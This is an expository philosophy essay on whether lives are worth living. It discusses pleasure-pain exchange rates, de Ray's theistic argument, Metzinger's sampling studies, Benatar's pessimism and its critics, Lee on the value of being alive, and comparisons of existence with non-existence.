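An exchange rate is the number of units of good experience needed to make up for one unit of bad. To score a life, we multiply its bad experience by the exchange rate and subtract the result from its good experience. If we ignore anything else that might matter, a life with 60 units of good experience and 20 of bad scores 60 minus 20 times the exchange rate.

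| Exchange rate | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 − (1 × 20) | +40 |
| 3 | 60 − (3 × 20) | 0 |
| 4 | 60 − (4 × 20) | −20 |

The life is the same in every row, so an optimist and a pessimist could agree about every pleasure and pain in it and still disagree about whether it was worth having.

Whether a rate of 1 is neutral depends on what the units measure. If they measure intensity, a rate of 1 means that a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good, which Mathison denies. If we instead define a unit of pleasure as whatever makes up for a unit of pain, the rate is 1 by definition, but people who disagreed about the rate would now disagree about how many units a migraine contains.

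Introspection doesn't seem to show how much pleasure it takes to offset a given amount of pain, because a person can attend to a migraine or a good dinner without finding an exchange rate in either. We could instead ask which trades people would accept. Benatar points out that we would not accept an hour of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure, which suggests that the rate is above 1 for extreme experiences. But many people willingly risk a mild headache for a good party, so the rate may rise with the intensity of the pain. Some people think no amount of pleasure could make up for the worst suffering.

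People's answers also depend on when we ask them. A man with a kidney stone might give up a year of pleasures to end the pain, and a month later regret the trade. During the pain he knows how it feels but can hardly think about anything else, and afterwards he is calm but may have forgotten how bad it was. Philosophers who think value depends on attitudes can say that the right trade-off between pain and pleasure for him is the one he would accept after reflecting on both points of view. But then two people with exactly the same experiences could accept different trade-offs, and only one of them might have a life worth having.

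### De Ray's argument

Some philosophers doubt that we could do the sum even if we knew the rate. De Ray (2022), in *Is the desire for life rational?*, uses this doubt to argue against the view that nothing supernatural exists. A life is worthwhile, in de Ray's sense, if its benefits outweigh its costs for the person living it. In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. It is rational to want to live.
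2. Wanting to live is irrational unless there are strong reasons to think that life is worthwhile.
3. If nothing supernatural exists, there are no such reasons.
4. So if nothing supernatural exists, it is irrational to want to live.
5. So something supernatural exists.

De Ray expects few people to deny that it is generally rational to want to live. If Bob is drowning, we ought to save him, even if he would die painlessly and without knowing it. This would be hard to explain if his desire to live were as pointless as a desire to count the blades of grass on his lawn.

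To support the second premise, de Ray imagines someone who longs for a gadget and then discovers that the longing comes entirely from manipulative advertising. If there is no good reason to think the gadget is worth buying, it seems irrational to keep wanting it.

The third premise depends on the claim that nobody can add up the good and bad in a life. If only pleasure and pain matter, we would have to compare the length, frequency and intensity of far too many experiences, many of which we remember badly. Counting satisfied and frustrated desires is no easier. Other theories of well-being list several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, but there is no standard way to weigh a successful career against a series of failed relationships. We also can't rule out future disasters like the ones Job suffers in the Bible.

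People who believe in God can avoid adding up the goods and harms in a life. De Ray argues that God could make every human life worthwhile, for example by offering eternal happiness after death, and that a perfectly good God would do so. An endless good would outweigh any finite amount of suffering, whatever finite weight we gave that suffering. Some believers also think that people risk eternal suffering in hell. De Ray replies that a good God would not allow this risk if it meant that life was not clearly worthwhile.

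This gives a reason to think life is worthwhile only to someone who already has reason to believe in God, and many people think the amount of suffering in the world is evidence against God's existence. The believer also assumes that eternal happiness would be good.

De Ray thinks that someone who doesn't believe in God can't infer that life is worthwhile from the fact that we evolved to want to live, for much the same reason that Street gave about value. Wanting to live helped our ancestors survive long enough to have children, and it would have done so even if their lives had contained far more pain than pleasure.

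### Whether we want life for its own sake

De Ray accepts that some desires need no further reason. People want happiness for its own sake, and being unable to say why doesn't make them irrational. If the desire for life is basic in this way, the second premise is false.

De Ray tests whether we want life for its own sake by asking us to compare annihilation with dreamless sleep for the rest of our lives. If we did, we should at least slightly prefer the sleep. Since we don't, de Ray concludes that we want life only for other things, such as happiness.

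De Ray's test, a choice between dreamless sleep and annihilation, shows that most people don't want to be biologically alive for its own sake. But they may still want conscious life for its own sake, since a dreamless sleeper is not conscious. De Ray could replace the sleep with an experience of faint brightness, but many people would probably not prefer that to annihilation either. Perhaps people want to go on thinking, talking to the people they know and finding out what happens next. Wanting this for its own sake is not much like being talked into wanting a gadget.

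De Ray could reply that even a basic desire can be irrational if satisfying it would have bad enough consequences. A man may love skiing for its own sake, but he should stop if he knows that the next run will cripple him. But he then has a strong reason not to ski. De Ray's argument requires the stronger claim that the desire to live is irrational merely because we lack strong reasons to think that life is worthwhile.

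The argument may also demand too much evidence. We can see that a forest has more leaves than trees without counting either. Similarly, a woman who has enjoyed most of her days for thirty years and has seldom been in pain has some reason to think her life has been worthwhile and that next year will be too. She could be wrong, but people reasonably take jobs without knowing how they will turn out. De Ray makes this point in defence of believers, who may not know whether they will be saved.

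De Ray also considers the objection that life seems worthwhile, and that this is reason enough to believe it is. De Ray replies that the horrors many people suffer are what we would expect if life were not worthwhile, so they give us reason to doubt the impression. But by the same reasoning, friendship and good meals are evidence that life is worthwhile. Weighing them against the horrors would again require an exchange rate, which better counting could not provide.

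### Asking people about single moments

When a total is too large to count, researchers usually take a sample. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, describes two small pilot studies that did this with advanced philosophy students in Mainz. A server sent the students ten text messages a day at random times for a week. Each time, they decided whether they would take the moment just before the phone vibrated into an eternal afterlife made up only of moments they had chosen to relive.

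The students chose between 0 and 36 moments each. The average was 11.8, or almost 31% of the moments sampled. This suggests that they rated only about 38 of the 70 on average. In another version, Metzinger's group left out the afterlife and asked whether the students would like to relive the moment. They said yes to just over 28% of the moments.

Many of the students were surprised and began to explain the result away. Some said that most of their moments were neutral, or that only the best experiences and the memory of them made a life good. Metzinger suspects that people tell themselves an optimistic story about their lives because noticing how few moments they value might paralyse them. But the students may have been right that a life can be good even if few of its moments are worth reliving. Few notes of a symphony are worth hearing again on their own, and a person can be glad to have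 read a detective story without wanting to reread it. Metzinger also warns that the students were not a representative sample and that the results were not statistically significant.

Another study asked people which experiences they would skip. Participants would have skipped 40% of their lives. Their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of participants the bad outweighed the good. The sample was somewhat skewed towards wealthier and better-educated people. Fast Company quotes a summary of the then-unpublished results, and critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) traces it to William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

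The blog post's title overstates the results. Someone may want to skip a dull bus journey without thinking that it makes her life worse. If we take the figures at face value, the good still outweighed the bad for most participants. The students in Mainz seem gloomier partly because they answered a harder question, since a moment can be worth having once without being worth repeating.

Sampling can also miss the worst moments, because few people answer a questionnaire while in agony. OPIS's *How to quantify global human suffering?* describes a pilot survey in which 485 people rated how they felt at the time and estimated how much they had suffered over a year. The yearly estimates almost certainly exaggerated the duration of much of the suffering, but they captured extreme suffering that the momentary ratings may have missed.

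These studies can show roughly how people judge their experiences. Participants who weigh good experiences against bad ones decide for themselves how much of one offsets the other. But their answers don't show that those judgments are correct, or that a life is worth no more than its separate moments.

### Benatar on the quality of life

Besides his asymmetry about absent pleasures and pains, Benatar has a separate argument that even the best lives go badly. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he sets it out in three steps:

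1. People's judgements of their own lives are unreliable. They tend to be optimistic, they get used to misfortune, and they compare themselves with others, so they overlook harms that everyone suffers.
2. Once we count what they overlook, their lives are much worse than they think.
3. Even if this is wrong, every new person risks terrible suffering, so having children is like playing Russian roulette with someone else's life.

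According to *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* (Landau, 2021), Benatar thinks people overlook discomforts such as hunger, tiredness, itches and waiting in queues. He also thinks life is biased towards the bad, because there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure, and an injury can happen in an instant but take months to heal.

In a 2008 review, the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa objected that Benatar had ignored the balance of pleasure and pain. Nagasawa thought it reasonable to believe that the pleasure in most lives usually compensates for the pain. Benatar replied in *Yujin Nagasawa's Review* that Nagasawa had given no argument for this. He added that an earlier draft of the review gave reasons, which Nagasawa removed after seeing Benatar's reply to them.

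Most people believe Nagasawa's claim, but it needs support, because whether pleasure compensates for pain depends on the exchange rate between them. De Ray adds that compensation would not be enough. If the good only made up for the bad, as it does in our example at a rate of 3, a person would have no more reason to want the life than not to want it.

Landau replies in more detail with the example of Anna, who has many powerful pleasures and only a few weak, brief pains. Even if it takes several units of good to offset one unit of bad, her life can still be good overall. This holds for any finite ratio, provided she has enough good. If Anna has 60 units of good and 5 of bad, her life is good overall as long as it takes fewer than 12 units of good to offset one of bad. Since Benatar's claim is about all lives, one real person like Anna would refute it. Benatar could say that no such person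 exists, but he would then need to show that even the luckiest people have far more pain than they seem to.

Benatar's evidence of bias is supposed to show that people overestimate how well their lives are going. The philosopher Saul Smilansky points out that people report more happiness in countries where we would expect them to be happier. Benatar replies that people everywhere might still overestimate. He is right that this is possible, because if everyone overestimated by the same amount, people in the happier countries would still report more happiness.

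But the size of the error also matters. Landau notes that the psychologists Benatar relies on usually describe these illusions as mild. If so, people who think their lives are excellent may have merely good ones. The reviewer of *Better Never to Have Been* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also doubts that everyone could be so wrong about the value of their lives without being badly wrong about the facts.

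Benatar also argues that we should judge our lives against perfection. By that standard they fall far short, because we know very little of what we could know and live for less than a century. Landau answers that Warren Buffett is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything on Earth, but he is not poor. Benatar compares his standard to marking students' work out of 100, which still lets a teacher choose a lower pass mark. But this comparison counts against him, because knowing that a life falls far short of 100 doesn't tell us whether it passes. *Is the Quality of Life Objectively Evaluable on Naturalism?* (2023) argues that if nothing supernatural exists, there is no basis for an objective judgement of life as negative as Benatar's. De Ray's doubts about the tally would count equally against confident pessimists and confident optimists.

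### Whether being alive adds value of its own

If Nagel was right that experience itself adds something positive, and this added value was more than 20 units, the life in our example would be worth having even at an exchange rate of 4.

Lee argues in *The Neutrality of Life* that there is no such extra value. "Life" here means the existence of a being whose life can go well or badly, not biological life. Lee asks how the extra value would depend on a life's length.

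On the simplest view, every year of conscious life adds the same amount of value. An endless life of neutral experiences, with no pleasure, knowledge or friendship, would then have infinite value. It would be better than an excellent life of any finite length, which is very hard to believe.

Perhaps every life instead gets the same fixed amount of value, however long it lasts. To make a mildly bad life of 73 years worth living, that amount would have to outweigh 73 years of badness. If nearly all of this badness were squeezed into one minute, that minute would be about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the longer life. Yet a life consisting only of that minute would still be worth living.

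A defender could try to avoid both results by saying that the extra value grows with time but never goes above a limit, *c*. Lee uses this formula, where *t* is the length of the life in years and *n* is the number of years it takes to reach half the limit:

value of being alive = *c* × *t* / (*t* + *n*)

A very large *n* again makes the endless grey life better than a good human life, and a very small *n* again makes short lives of terrible suffering worth living. Lee therefore tries a middle value, 73.

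| Life | Value from being alive | Value from its contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless grey life | *c* | 0 | *c* |
| Bad life of 73 years | *c*/2 | Just above −*c*/2 | Just above 0 |
| Good life of 73 years | *c*/2 | Just below *c*/2 | Just below *c* |
| Awful life of 1 year | *c*/74 | Just above −*c*/74 | Just above 0 |

The endless grey life is still slightly better than the good one. The awful life is also worth living, although it is nearly twice as bad per year as the bad life.

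These results are less shocking than the earlier ones. Someone who thinks the bad life is worth living might accept a year twice as bad. The good life is also only as good as the bad life is bad, so it may be just mildly pleasant. But most people would still choose 73 mildly pleasant years over an eternity of grey, and on Nagel's view they have no reason to.

Defenders could make the extra value of being alive depend on how much good a life contains. This avoids the problem, but Lee objects that we should then attribute the extra value to the good things themselves rather than to being alive. Defenders could also say that the value of being alive cannot be compared with the value of what a life contains. But then it could not make up for suffering, and people believed in it because it was supposed to do that.

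If Lee is right, a life is worth living only because of what it contains. Lee points out that this doesn't settle whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

### Comparing a life with never having existed

A score of zero describes a life whose good and bad exactly balance, and someone who never exists has no life to score. Cox's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out the argument of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought this made it impossible to compare existing with never existing. To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. But non-existence is not a condition that anyone can be in, so nobody can be worse off for having come into existence or, by the same reasoning, better off.

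The difficulty with this argument is the case of a child who would feel nothing but agony. Most people think it would be better for the child's own sake if her parents did not conceive her. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that existence can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Benatar also makes the comparison, by considering the interests of the person who would exist.

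Some philosophers say that existence can be good or bad for someone without being better or worse for her than never existing. This lets them condemn creating a child whose life would be bad for her without assigning her any level of well-being in a world where she never exists. But if we should prefer, for her sake, that she had never lived, it is hard to see why never living wouldn't have been better for her.

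Parfit compared creating a life with saving one. If a surgeon benefits a man by saving his life, even when this means amputating a limb, Parfit thought it plausible that causing someone to exist with a similar impairment could also be a benefit. Benatar replies that a life can be worth continuing without having been worth starting, because people who already exist have an interest in going on. Similarly, a student may have good reason to finish a degree she should never have begun, because she now has friends and plans that depend on it.

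Cox argues that existence is always a benefit. Pain can be good for us, as when we exercise, so Cox reasons that the good it shares with pleasure is the ability to experience anything at all. But the pain of exercise may be good only for what it leads to. Cox also argues that if existence were bad, walking into traffic would not be harmful. Benatar's distinction between starting a life and continuing one answers this, since someone who is already alive has an interest in staying alive.

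People who already exist can often avoid comparing their lives with never existing. A patient deciding whether to have a treatment that would give her five more years compares a longer life with a shorter one, and both would be hers. She still has to decide how much discomfort the extra years are worth.
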